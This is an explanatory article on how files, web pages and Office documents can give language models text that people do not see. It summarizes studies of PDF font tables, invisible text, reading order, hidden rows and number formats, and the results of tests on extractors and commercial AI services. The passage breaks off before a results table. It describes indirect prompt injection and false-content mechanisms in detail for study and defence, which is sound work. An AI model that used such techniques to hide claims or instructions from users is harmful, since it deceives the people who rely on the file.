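# Hidden instructions in files, web pages and recordings that are converted for language models

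## How does a file become something a language model can read?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Products built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, accept files as well as typed questions, so a user can upload a contract, a budget or a recording and ask for a summary. The model cannot open the file itself, so other software first converts it into a form the model can take in. The *ingestion path* is the chain of software between the uploaded or downloaded file and the model.

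The user, meanwhile, opens the same file in a different program, such as a PDF viewer, a spreadsheet application or a browser. The *human view* is what a person sees or hears on opening or playing a file in the ordinary way. The *model view* is the text, images or audio that the model receives after conversion. Any difference between the two is a *divergence*, and someone who deliberately creates one in a file can give the model material that its user never saw. Users have little chance to notice because, as *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out, products do not ordinarily display the converted text next to the document.

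### One sequence for everything

Models take their input in units called tokens. A text token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words take several. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a Gemini token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Images and audio become tokens too. In Gemini, a small image takes 258 tokens, and a larger one is cut into tiles that take 258 each. Audio takes 32 tokens per second, so a one-minute recording takes about 1,920.

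The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and the contents of the uploaded file as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). For example, in the sample requests in Anthropic's developer documentation, *PDF support*, the PDF and the question about it are next to each other in one user message.

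Developers use special tags to mark which parts of this stream are the developer's instructions, which are the user's words, and which are the output of a tool such as a web browser. The model is supposed to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to use material from a tool to inform its answer without following it as instructions. But the model has to learn to respect these tags. The same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, so models lack a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data, according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026).

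### Instructions in outside material

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model retrieves web pages, emails or files, a stranger can affect a user they have no contact with. The stranger plants instructions where the model is likely to find them, so that the model follows those instructions instead of its user. They named this *indirect prompt injection*. Early work on attacks against language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

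Research on this problem included hidden instructions from the start. At the time, Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar where Bing Chat could read the page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They also expected that models able to process images would create more places to hide instructions.

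Hiding instructions in a file resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models allow no equivalent, because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token to predict. Training and labeling can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks they may never rule it out. The article's example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text directing the system to approve it.

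What counts as an injection also depends on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, so it can't be classified by inspecting it alone. An injection can also be present without succeeding, since the model may ignore it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats presence and success as separate events, which matters when interpreting success rates.

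### Three decisions in every extraction

Most documents reach a model through an *extractor*, software that pulls text out of a file without drawing the page. A Word file is a bundle of linked parts (body, headers, footnotes, comments, styles), and a PDF is largely a list of commands for painting characters at given positions, so neither contains one continuous run of plain text. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Office documents, Li (2026) divides extraction into three decisions.

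*Selection* determines which parts of the file are read and which count as visible. The body text goes in, but the extractor's developer decides whether to include the footer, the notes under a slide, or a row that the spreadsheet's owner has hidden.

*Interpretation* concerns the difference between what a file stores and what an application displays. A spreadsheet cell holds a value and a rule for displaying it. A cell that stores 0.2 may appear as 20%, and one that stores a count of days may appear as a date. An extractor that doesn't apply the rule outputs the stored value. PDFs have a similar problem with letters, because the shape on the page and the letter an extractor recovers come from separate entries in the file.

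*Serialization* means choosing the order in which a page's columns, tables and scattered text boxes become a single line of text. It is necessary because a model's input, unlike a page, has only one dimension. A PDF's commands may draw words in a different order from the one in which people read them. The Office format prescribes no reading order for the boxes on a slide, so each extractor applies its own rule.

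Programs differ in how they make these decisions, and all ten extractors in Li's tests differed somewhere from what a person would see. A user seldom knows which program is converting a file. Chat assistants run proprietary conversions that their makers do not describe in detail. Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs to complete a task, often write their own extraction script on the spot and may write a different one the next time.

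The documentation that vendors do publish shows how much selection alone can change what a model receives. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *File inputs* described three ways of processing developers' uploads. A PDF became text plus page images. A Word or PowerPoint file became text only, without its embedded pictures and charts. For a spreadsheet, the system parsed up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and added a summary written by a model. Row 1,001 is in the human view for anyone who scrolls down, but this path leaves it out of the model view, even without an attacker.

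### Drawing the page first

The alternative to extraction is *rendering*, in which software draws the file as it would appear on a screen or on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) then recovers text from the pixels of the image, or a vision model takes the image itself as input. Both start from the same picture that a person would look at, so text that is in the file but not on the drawn page does not reach the model directly.

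Li estimates that extracting a document's text costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the document and having a vision model read it. In Li's timings, a popular extractor took 63 milliseconds per document, while rendering it with two different programs and reading the results took about 12 seconds. Extracted text is also compact and keeps the structure of tables and sheets, and developers can split it into pieces and index it for search. Extraction is therefore the more common method.

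For PDFs, large vendors combine the two. Anthropic converts each page into an image and supplies it with the page's extracted text. OpenAI does the same for models that can process images. Google's *Document understanding* says that Gemini reads PDF pages by vision and, from Gemini 3 onward, also receives the text embedded in the file; it receives other file types as text only, without the visual elements people would see in the rendered version. Combining the two helps a model read charts and small print, but it lacks the protection of rendering alone because the model also receives embedded text that the page doesn't show.

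The path can also change while the model stays the same. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, one of the interfaces to Claude can process a PDF as text only or as text and images. By Anthropic's figures, a three-page file takes about 1,000 tokens in the first mode and about 7,000 in the second. The interface uses text only unless the developer has turned on citations, a feature that few people would connect with how the model receives a page. Liu and Ming found that which hidden instructions got through depended mainly on the ingestion path and much less on the model.

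### What a faithful conversion requires

No conversion reproduces everything, and most losses do no harm. Liu and Ming propose a condition that separates the differences that matter from those that do not. Take a document D. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in it, and X(D) the set of claims in the text that an extractor produces. The condition has two halves:

- *Soundness*: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
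- *Completeness*: X(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is *material* if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the answer to the user's question or the facts in a summary.

In an invented example, a carpenter bills a customer $480 for a bookcase, and a line in the invoice's footer adds that delivery costs $60, payable to the driver. The customer uploads the invoice and asks an assistant for the total cost. The right answer is $540, including delivery.

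| What the model view contains | Likely answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices; the logo is missing and the line breaks have moved | $540 | Faithful |
| Both prices, plus a $200 deposit still owing that appears nowhere on the page | $740 | Unsound: a claim absent from the human view |
| A bookcase at $4,800, with delivery at $60 | $4,860 | Unsound: a claim that contradicts the human view |
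| The bookcase at $480; the footer is missing | $480 | Incomplete |

Materiality depends on the question. If the customer had asked only for the carpenter's name, the missing footer would not have mattered. The condition is therefore easy to apply to a test with a known question, but hard to apply to a system that converts a file once and stores the text for later questions, because nobody can tell in advance which line will matter.

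The condition also requires a definition of what "a person can see". Li uses an application's default view, which is print layout in Word, the sheet view in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint. But Microsoft Office and its free rival LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Liu and Ming opened their test files in ten programs and kept a file only if none of them displayed the planted claim. Chang and colleagues treat content as visible or hidden relative to a stated way of inspecting the file, which can include assistive technology. The description attached to a photograph is then part of the human view for a blind person who listens to the document through a screen reader, but usually not for a sighted colleague with the same file open.

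### Three ways to do harm

A *hidden instruction* is an indirect prompt injection that does not appear in the human view. In the carpenter's invoice, it might tell the assistant to recommend immediate payment, whatever the customer asked. It works only if the model follows it, and developers train their models to give such text no authority.

*False content* can mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. The version of the invoice with the invented deposit contains no command, and an assistant that answers $740 has done what the customer asked, using the text it received. Li distinguishes this kind of misinformation from prompt injection because it changes the reading of the document but not the task. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still repeat the false total, and a detector that looks for commands would find none. In Liu and Ming's tests, which planted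 harmless claims rather than orders, all seven commercial services let at least one kind of PDF divergence through. Li's Office files misled each of eight assistants and coding agents at least once.

*Omission* is the hardest of these harms to notice because it adds nothing to the text. Footers and footnotes tend to hold limits, exceptions and disclaimers. If they are lost in conversion, a summary can mislead even though every sentence in it is correct, and nothing in it shows that something is missing. An attacker can exploit this by putting an inconvenient clause in a part of the file that extractors skip, and an honest author who uses a footer can cause the same omission by accident.

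A customer who compares the page with the answer will catch a wrong total. According to Li, the risk is greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output, for example when a manager approves an invoice on screen and the accounts department takes the amount from an assistant. The risk also spreads when an organization indexes the file for search, because the hidden text can then affect answers to colleagues who never opened the document.

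### Why files hold content that nobody sees

Much unseen content is there to help people, so being hidden does not by itself make content suspicious. Writers attach descriptions to pictures so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind people. Speakers write notes beneath their slides that the audience does not see; Li found such notes in 71% of a sample of 312 real presentations. Spreadsheet authors hide the rows that hold their workings.

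PDFs carry a separate record of their text for similar reasons. A font may number its letters in its own way, and software then cannot identify the letters from the drawn shapes alone. The record lets a reader search the document for a word, copy a sentence or have the text read aloud.

All this can be useful to a model. A user who asks an assistant to turn a slide deck into a speech probably wants the notes included, and discarding every picture description would serve blind users badly. Liu and Ming therefore allow extracted text to differ from the drawn page, but they ask that the ingestion path determine which differences are legitimate and block changes that nobody has checked.

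File formats vary in how much the text extracted from a file can differ from what a viewer shows. In Li's comparison, plain text and simple data files allow little difference, because the stored characters are more or less what a viewer shows. Web pages and emails add styling that can hide or move text. Office files allow the most difference, because they spread their content over linked parts and store values separately from their appearance. The PDF standard also permits a page's recoverable text to differ from its appearance. Its writers had little reason to forbid this, because they wrote it before anyone fed documents to language models.

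## How can a PDF show one text and give the model another?

The carpenter's invoice can show $480 in a PDF viewer while an extractor returns $4,800. Both programs are working correctly, but they use different parts of the file.

### Shapes and letters

To put an R on the page, a PDF gives a font, a position and a code number. The viewer finds the outline that the font stores under that code and draws it, whether it is an R, a Greek letter or a picture of a fish.

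Most software stores text as Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each letter and symbol. A PDF page is instead the end product of typesetting, after software has settled the exact shape and place of every character. In *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, Wyatt (2022), chief technology officer of the format's industry body, the PDF Association, calls the belief that PDF pages store text as Unicode a very common misunderstanding.

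An extractor starts from the same code number as the viewer but has to turn it into a letter. Liu and Ming describe the order of steps that the standard lays down:

1. If the font comes with a table that matches codes to Unicode letters, the extractor uses the table.
2. If there is no table, it looks up the names that the font gives its shapes and infers the letters from those.
3. If there are no usable names either, it treats the code number itself as the letter.

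A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page, mainly for screen readers and copying. Some extractors output this text instead of the letters they would otherwise recover, and others ignore it.

The viewer uses neither the table nor the replacement text when it paints the page. If the table maps the shape R to the letter A, the page still shows an R, but the extractor returns an A every time that code occurs. ISO 32000, the international standard for PDF, does not require the two results to agree. Liu and Ming think the problem arises when a company builds a product on the assumption that the file's separate record of its text is true, and they do not consider the format itself defective.

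A PDF's stored text is sometimes wrong by accident. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared Gemini's transcription of a PDF with the text that Adobe Acrobat exported from it. The two differed in 3.34% of words, but most of the differences came from the PDF's stored text rather than from Gemini's errors. In about 175 places, a faulty table had turned a capital V, I or X into a small letter, so the export contained "COvID-19" and "SUv" even though the page looked right to a reader. In roughly 480 others, the export had kept hyphens from line breaks in the middle of words.

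### The same trick in 2017

In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues used mismatched fonts to attack three kinds of service that extracted text from PDFs long before chatbots did.

Large academic conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers, by comparing the frequent words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the matching system used by INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, and loaded it with 2,094 papers by 114 committee members of a security conference. Using 100 other papers as test submissions, they showed that an author could steer a paper toward a chosen reviewer by making the software extract different words in place of some of its key words, without changing how the paper looked to readers.

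They also tested Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism. Scrambling all of a paper's stored text reduced its similarity score to zero, but honest papers share common phrases with other work, so zero would look odd. The researchers therefore scrambled only part of the text of ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5% and 15%.

Markwood and colleagues attacked search engines last. They submitted five well-known papers whose stored text did not match what appeared on the page. They report that Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the papers under text that a reader would not see. Google also indexed the papers, but the attack failed there.

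All these services avoided OCR because of the computation it requires. To reduce that computation, Markwood and colleagues proposed using OCR to check each character in the embedded fonts once, instead of every character on every page. A document of 50,000 to 75,000 characters might then need only 100 to 2,000 checks.

The systems of 2017 mostly counted and matched words, so the damage was a badly chosen reviewer, missed plagiarism or a misleading search result. A language model also answers questions about what the words mean, so changing one name or amount in the stored text can change its answer.

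### Four families of divergence

In a study published in June 2026, Liu and Ming searched systematically for such mismatches. They used a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and had a language model propose places where two reasonable programs might behave differently. They then tested these guesses by running files through open-source PDF software. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 produced different results in different programs, and in 72 of those the extracted text differed. Many of the 72 had the same underlying cause, and merging them left 25 distinct mechanisms. Liu and Ming found no counterpart for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models. They do not present the list as complete.

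The mechanisms fall into four families.

**Replacement text** covers three mechanisms in which the file declares letters that differ from the ones it draws, either in a font's table or in text attached to part of the page. In one of the study's illustrations, the page shows the word SAFE but the extractor returns FRAUD. A search for hidden passages would find nothing, because every word on the page is visible and the file contains no extra words.

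Eleven mechanisms use **unseen text**, which is ordinary text in the file that a person cannot see once the viewer has drawn the page. It may be transparent, too small to read, the same color as the page, outside the page's edge, underneath something else, or on a layer that the file turns off. An extractor that collects text without working out how it would look returns the hidden text along with the visible text.

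Three mechanisms change the **reading order**. Every word is visible, but the extractor returns the words in a different order than a person reads them.

**Font decoding** covers eight mechanisms in which the font lacks some of the information that an extractor needs. Viewers generally still draw the page correctly, but extractors have to guess the letters, and they use different rules to do so. A page that shows ABC might come out as ABC from one program and CAB from another, and some mechanisms turn English letters into Chinese characters. Because the result depends heavily on the program, an attacker has less control over it than over replacement or unseen text.

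The reading-order family is the easiest to follow on paper. Take a page with six items in two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

Suppose a PDF page shows six letters in two columns, with A and B in the first row, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third. A person who reads across the rows gets A B C D E F. But the file can draw the letters in any order, because each one has its own position. If the file draws the left column first and then the right, an extractor that follows the order of the commands returns A C E B D F. One that reconstructs the rows from the positions may return A B C D E F. Both outputs contain the same six letters, so a check for missing or added words would not detect the difference in order.

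The conversion damages the connections between items. If A, C and E are the names of three swimmers and B, D and F are their times, the model receives three names followed by three times and can probably pair them up again. But if one swimmer did not finish and the time is blank, the model receives three names and two times, with nothing to show which swimmer has no time.

No fixed rule gives the right reading order for every page. People read a two-column newspaper article down the left column and then down the right, so an extractor that went across the rows would mix up the sentences. The extractor has to work out the page's layout, and it can get this wrong even when nobody designed the file to mislead it.

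### Results from 16 programs

For each mechanism, Liu and Ming made a one-page file containing a harmless marker, and ran the 25 files through 16 programs. Ten of the programs can both draw a page and extract its text. For each of these, they compared the extracted text with the same program's drawing, so a mismatch could not simply reflect a difference between one company's viewer and another's extractor.

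Each of the ten programs extracted text that differed from what it displayed for some of the files. Adobe Acrobat did so for 9 of the 25 mechanisms, the fewest in the group. PDFium, the open-source software that displays PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, did so for 22. The rest were in between, including Ghostscript at 11 and MuPDF and PDF Expert at 19 each.

A low count does not guarantee a faithful conversion. The study counts a mechanism as exposed only if the program returns wrong text, and records errors and empty results separately as failures. Acrobat failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files, which helped keep its count down. Such a failure still leaves the user without the text, but it is much easier to notice than a wrong word.

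The other six programs produce text for later software to use. Their counts ranged from 10 for LlamaParse and 11 for OpenDataLoader to 20 for PyPDF, a common open-source library. LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader were designed with language models in mind and returned less of the planted text than the older libraries did, but the text they returned still came from several families.

The results also show a conflict between safety and accessibility. Five of the ten drawing programs returned false text from the kind of attachment that screen readers use. None of the six text-only programs did, because they ignore such attachments, so they would also miss accurate text in them. They do use the font's table of letters, and all six returned false text when that table was false.

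### Results from seven commercial services

A false sentence extracted from a PDF does harm only when a model uses it. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven services that accept PDFs through an API, which lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1.

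The models had two ordinary tasks. In one, the model had to summarize a short news story in two or three sentences, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated a claim that was not on the visible page. In the other, the model had to answer a question using a few words from the document, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the false answer instead of the visible one. Some mechanisms suited only one task and others suited both, which made 36 combinations of mechanism and task. Each combination was tested ten times on each service.

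GPT-5.4 let false content through for 21 of the 25 mechanisms; Grok, Kimi and Qwen for 17 each; Claude for 15; GLM for 14; and Gemini for 12.

These totals count a mechanism if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but a stricter threshold would have changed them little. In the summary task, 65 of the 69 successful pairings of mechanism and service worked at least eight times out of ten. In the question task, 96 of the 100 successful pairings did. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely (ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%), but they are enough to show that most mechanisms worked either nearly every time on a given service or not at all.

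A model might also produce a false answer by chance, or because something in the visible story suggested it. To rule this out, the researchers removed the mechanism from every file, left the visible text and the question unchanged, and ran each combination five times on each service. None of these 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer. They also checked every successful summary by hand, and did not count responses that only warned that the file contained text the reader could not see.

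The services differed in which mechanisms they let through, as well as how many. GPT-5.4 let through every replacement-text and unseen-text mechanism, and Gemini let through ten of the eleven unseen-text mechanisms. Only Qwen-Long let through all three reading-order mechanisms. GLM let through all the unseen-text mechanisms but only one of the eight font-decoding mechanisms. Kimi let through all the replacement-text mechanisms but blocked some of the unseen-text ones.

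The study catalogs 25 mechanisms by which things can go wrong, but does not weight them by how often they occur in real files or how likely an attacker is to choose them. The number that work on a model therefore should not be read as a probability. An attacker needs only one that works, so Gemini's lower count (12, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4) does not make it safe.

Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) had reached a similar result in February with a narrower test that used only fonts whose displayed letters differed from the stored ones. They tested six platforms. Most platforms that relied on extracted text read the wrong words, while those that used OCR on the displayed page were robust.

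That robustness does not extend to services that send page images together with the extracted text. OpenAI lets developers choose how detailed the images are, but it includes the text at every setting. Google describes Gemini as reading PDFs with "native vision", yet 12 mechanisms for supplying false text worked through its API. A model that receives both versions could notice the conflict, but in these tests the models usually treated the false text as an ordinary part of the document.

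### Same model, different route

The seven companies' models differ in many ways besides how they handle PDFs, so comparing them cannot show where the problem arises. Liu and Ming therefore also sent the same files to the same models by other routes. The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of 25, that let false content through.

| Model | Its maker's API | Web chat | Another company's cloud |
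|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 was less exposed on Azure than through OpenAI's own API, while Claude's count on Bedrock was unchanged. Claude and Grok were more exposed in web chat than through the API, GPT-5.4 and Kimi were less exposed, and GLM was the same. Gemini's count in web chat dropped to zero on one-page files, but not on a very long one. Qwen's count also fell, but its web product used a different model from the API, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the route.

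By contrast, changing the model but keeping the company's service did not change the result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which range from a small, cheap model to a much more capable one, all let through the same 15 mechanisms. If a more capable model were better at spotting false stored text, Opus should have done better than Haiku. More likely, all three received the same converted text from a shared service and relied on it.

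OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each let through 21 mechanisms, while GPT-5.5 let through 18. A change in the conversion software can account for this improvement without a smarter model, because the same three mechanisms had also stopped working when GPT-5.4 ran on Azure, where the model was nominally the same. All three relied on text too small, too flat or too far off the page to see. The replacement-text mechanisms and most of the font-decoding ones still worked on both GPT-5.5 and the Azure version of GPT-5.4.

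Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem either. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for doing this, each have their own PDF extractor. False content reached the model's input for 16 mechanisms in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. These counts are not quite comparable with those for the commercial services, because here the researchers inspected what the application passed to the model and did not require the model to repeat the false content. LM Studio also timed out on three of the font-decoding files.

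These results support the study's main conclusion, that exposure depends more on the ingestion path than on the model. The test is imperfect because the companies do not disclose their conversion software, so the researchers had to infer its behavior from the answers. They also did not isolate the model's own contribution by giving identical converted text to models from different companies. The comparison of three Claude models comes closest to doing so, if the three share a conversion service.

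In a separate test, a four-page file produced a different combination of outputs in each of the 16 programs from the earlier experiment, so these extractors left recognizable traces. Two short test files were also enough to tell apart seven of the PDF loaders available in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. An auditor could use such files to find out what kind of text a product is giving its model. With a commercial service, though, the result only suggests a type of behavior, because updates and later processing can alter the traces. The company's name is a poor guide too, since Adobe's desktop program and its online extraction service were each exposed to some mechanisms that the other was not.

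Routes also change for reasons unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a PDF that exceeds 110,000 tokens, or about 350 pages of mixed text and images, goes into a search index, from which ChatGPT retrieves the parts that seem relevant to a question. Unless the developer has specified an engine, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, uses a model's own PDF processing if it has any and an OCR engine if it doesn't. If a company tests a model through one route and deploys it through another, its tests don't cover the system its customers will use.

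### Since March 2026

Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the study, and they say the coordination is ongoing. The tests of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 extended the March measurements to newer models. In *Noroboto* (2026), an informal test, the legal software maker Tritium found that most of the platforms it tried still relied on a PDF's stored text over its appearance.

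By November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions for developers used newer models in their examples, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 respectively, but still described the same combination of page images and extracted text. Neither set of instructions mentions checking that the images and text agree. Either company may have added such a check, or improved its extractor, without documenting it. The March counts may therefore not apply to the newer models, but they are a reason to repeat the tests on them.

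### False claims and hidden commands

Liu and Ming planted claims rather than commands, so their study provides strong evidence about what reaches a model but almost none about what a model will obey. They note that the same mechanisms could carry instructions, but leave open whether a model would follow them. GPT-5.4's 21 mechanisms therefore do not mean that it would obey commands hidden in those ways.

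Developers train models to resist a document's commands, but they can't train them to disregard its facts in the same way, because users usually want those facts reported. False claims will therefore probably succeed more often than commands, and the success rate for one is a poor estimate of the rate for the other.

The families also differ in what they can deliver. In the summary task, the authors used 13 mechanisms, all from the replacement-text and unseen-text families, to plant a whole false passage. They tested the other 12 only with short answers, most of which came out reordered or garbled. An instruction normally has to be a readable sentence, so the mechanisms that can deliver a passage matter most for prompt injection, and they also got through most widely.

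These mechanisms also work outside specially made one-page files. All 14 members of the two families were transferred into an existing PDF without changing the appearance of its first page, and each planted marker was recovered by at least one of the six text-only programs. This check tested only extraction, so it does not show how the commercial services would have answered questions about the altered file.

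## What do models read in Office documents that people do not see?

An ordinary Word, Excel or PowerPoint file contains more than its default view shows, even if nobody has tampered with it. People go on editing these files, so the formats also keep the formulas behind the figures, colleagues' comments and hidden rows. A PDF, by contrast, records the look of a finished page. Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview* (2008), an introduction to the standard behind all three Office formats, draws the same contrast.

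### A package of linked parts

An Office file is a ZIP archive, a single compressed file that holds many smaller files, called parts, and lists of how the parts relate to each other. The main text of a Word document is one part, and its headers, footers, footnotes and comments are in others. PowerPoint uses a separate part for each slide, each page of speaker notes and each design template. In an Excel file, one part holds the numbers in a worksheet and another holds the rules for displaying them.

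When an author hides a sentence, a row or a whole worksheet, the Office program marks it as hidden and stops displaying it, but keeps the words in the file. An extractor that collects the words without checking for these marks also returns the hidden text.

The format's designers wanted small programs to be able to use the files without supporting every feature. Ecma International's examples are a program that only updates copyright notices and one that reads slides aloud. To help such programs, an Office file can store results, such as the last calculated value of a formula, so that software that cannot calculate formulas can still show a number. An extractor is often a small program of this kind, and it can conform to the standard and still produce text that differs from what appears on screen.

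The stored results are themselves a source of divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, describe a worksheet in which Excel recalculates a cell on opening the file and displays 57,299, while an extractor returns the stored result, 92,874, which an attacker has planted. All eight spreadsheet tools in their tests returned the stored number from files like this. (The team includes both Liu and Ming, who carried out the PDF tests.)

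### What the default view leaves out

Office has a tool, the Document Inspector, for finding contents that people did not intend to send. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* lists what it looks for. Document properties include the title, the author and the name of the last person to save the file. Word files may have comments, tracked changes and hidden text. Excel files can have hidden rows, columns and worksheets, and PowerPoint files can have speaker notes, invisible objects and text boxes placed off the edge of a slide. Hidden slides, which PowerPoint skips during a slide show, and the descriptions attached to pictures can also contain text that people do not see.

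The tool does not detect white text on a white page in Word, or objects underneath other objects in any of the three programs. In Excel, it reports some items, such as the data saved with a pivot table, but does not remove them because the workbook might stop working without them.

Microsoft designed the Inspector to protect senders, who might otherwise reveal a private comment or a colleague's name. When a language model reads the file, the recipient may be the one who needs protection. The sender can know what is in a hidden row, while the recipient hands the file to an assistant without having seen it. Running the Inspector on incoming files would only partly help, because it also lists headers and footers, and a recipient who removed everything it found would lose visible text.

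Models also receive unseen content in routine work, without an attacker. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about financial spreadsheets. It converts the spreadsheets to plain text with every row and column, including any that are hidden in Excel. This also removes the styling that makes a section heading stand out, so the heading looks like another row of data.

### A budget of $1,000

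Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000. The cell's number format displays figures in thousands, as is common in financial documents, so Excel shows $1,000. An assistant that receives the stored value would report a budget of a million.

Li ran a cell like this through seven extractors that read spreadsheets. Six returned 1,000,000, while Apache Tika, a widely used open-source converter, applied the format and returned $1,000. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, Tika and the other seven spreadsheet tools all returned the stored value for two other types of number format.

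The six extractors read the cell correctly. Microsoft explains that a number format changes how a number looks but not the value Excel uses in its calculations, which appears in the formula bar above the sheet. A person could find the million by clicking on the cell, but someone reading the sheet in the ordinary way would have little reason to do so.

In an honest budget, the million is the correct amount, and a heading such as "in thousands of dollars" makes that clear to a reader. But if the same conversion gives the model 1,000,000 together with the heading, the model may wrongly report a billion.

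### A safety limit in the footer

The opposite failure occurs when an extractor drops something that a person can see. Li made a pump manual whose footer gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi. Anyone who opens the manual in Word can see the limit at the bottom of the page. But the file stores the footer separately from the main text, so an extractor that reads only the main text leaves it out.

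Developers understandably skip footers, which often repeat a page number or a company name and would clutter the text. If the user asks for the maximum pressure, the model will probably answer that the manual does not give one, and the user may go and look. If the user asks for a summary of the manual, the summary will omit the limit with no sign that it is missing.

### Ten extractors and 31 divergences

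The Office standard is more than 5,000 pages long and has thousands of elements, too many to check by hand for places where text might be. Li analyzed the source code of the libraries that extractors rely on to find which elements they can read. Li then put a unique marker in each place that could hold text, ran ten widely used extractors on the files and searched the output for the markers.

In 31 places, at least one extractor diverged from the human view.

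| Format | Places where unseen text came out | Places where visible text was missing |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

PowerPoint extractors mostly return too much text. Markitdown, a Microsoft converter, returned nine kinds of unseen text from presentations, including hidden slides, speaker notes, picture descriptions and the internal names of shapes. Word extractors mostly return too little, and two popular ones, python-docx and Unstructured, each dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

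Extractors that miss less visible text tend to return more text that people do not see. Tika missed visible text in only one of the 12 places, but returned unseen text in 15 of the 19. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency when they tested 21 constructs that make an extractor's output differ from what Office displays. The two converters with the broadest coverage, Markitdown and Tika, returned the planted text for 17 and 16 of the 21. Python-docx did so for only one of the eight Word constructs, but it is not clearly the safest choice for Word files, because Li's results show that it also loses the pump's pressure limit.

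Extraction can change even visible text. Li made a slide with four text boxes in two rows, which a person would read as A B C D. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the boxes in a different order. In Word, all six extractors joined neighboring pieces of text into one word. That is usually right, but it allows a hidden prefix to combine with a visible word and reverse its meaning.

The 19 places in Li's study and the 21 constructs in Liu and colleagues' are counts of different things. Li treats the slide show as the human view of a presentation, so speaker notes count as unseen. Liu and colleagues use the editing view, and they exclude speaker notes because Office displays them in a separate area. They also exclude white text on a white background, which several other studies treat as hidden.

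### How common these constructs are

Li searched 2,229 real files from a research collection and governments' open-data sites to see how often such content occurs. Li counted a construct only if it contained text or changed a displayed value.

| Format | Unseen in the default view | Visible, but dropped by some extractors |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes 71%, off-slide text 5%, hidden slides 1% | None measured |
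| Word (1,000 files) | Hidden text 7% | Footers 56%, headers 24%, footnotes 13%, text boxes 12% |
| Excel (917 files) | Hidden sheets 6%, comments 5%, hidden rows 5% | None measured |

In another 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format made a displayed value differ materially from the stored one, usually by scaling it, as in the budget example.

Liu and colleagues found lower rates for some of the same content. In their sample of 4,263 files, 17.5% had at least one of the 21 constructs, and fewer than 2% of the Word documents had text that the author had marked as hidden, compared with Li's 7%. The two studies used different collections and counting rules. Both collections were public, and organizations may clean up files before publishing them, so the rates in private contracts and budgets could well be higher.

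### Tests on eight products

In October 2026, Li tested five crafted documents on four chat assistants and four coding agents. One had a false security certification in hidden text, and another was the pump manual with its limit in the footer. A third used a number format that scaled down the displayed total. The fourth was a slide whose text boxes an extractor might read in the wrong order, which would swap the two parties to a contract clause. In the last, a hidden prefix turned "authorized" into "unauthorized". None contained an instruction to the model.

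Each product received each document ten times, for 400 trials in total. Li counted a product as misled if its answer adopted the false reading and did not mention any discrepancy. The table shows in how many of the ten trials each product was misled.

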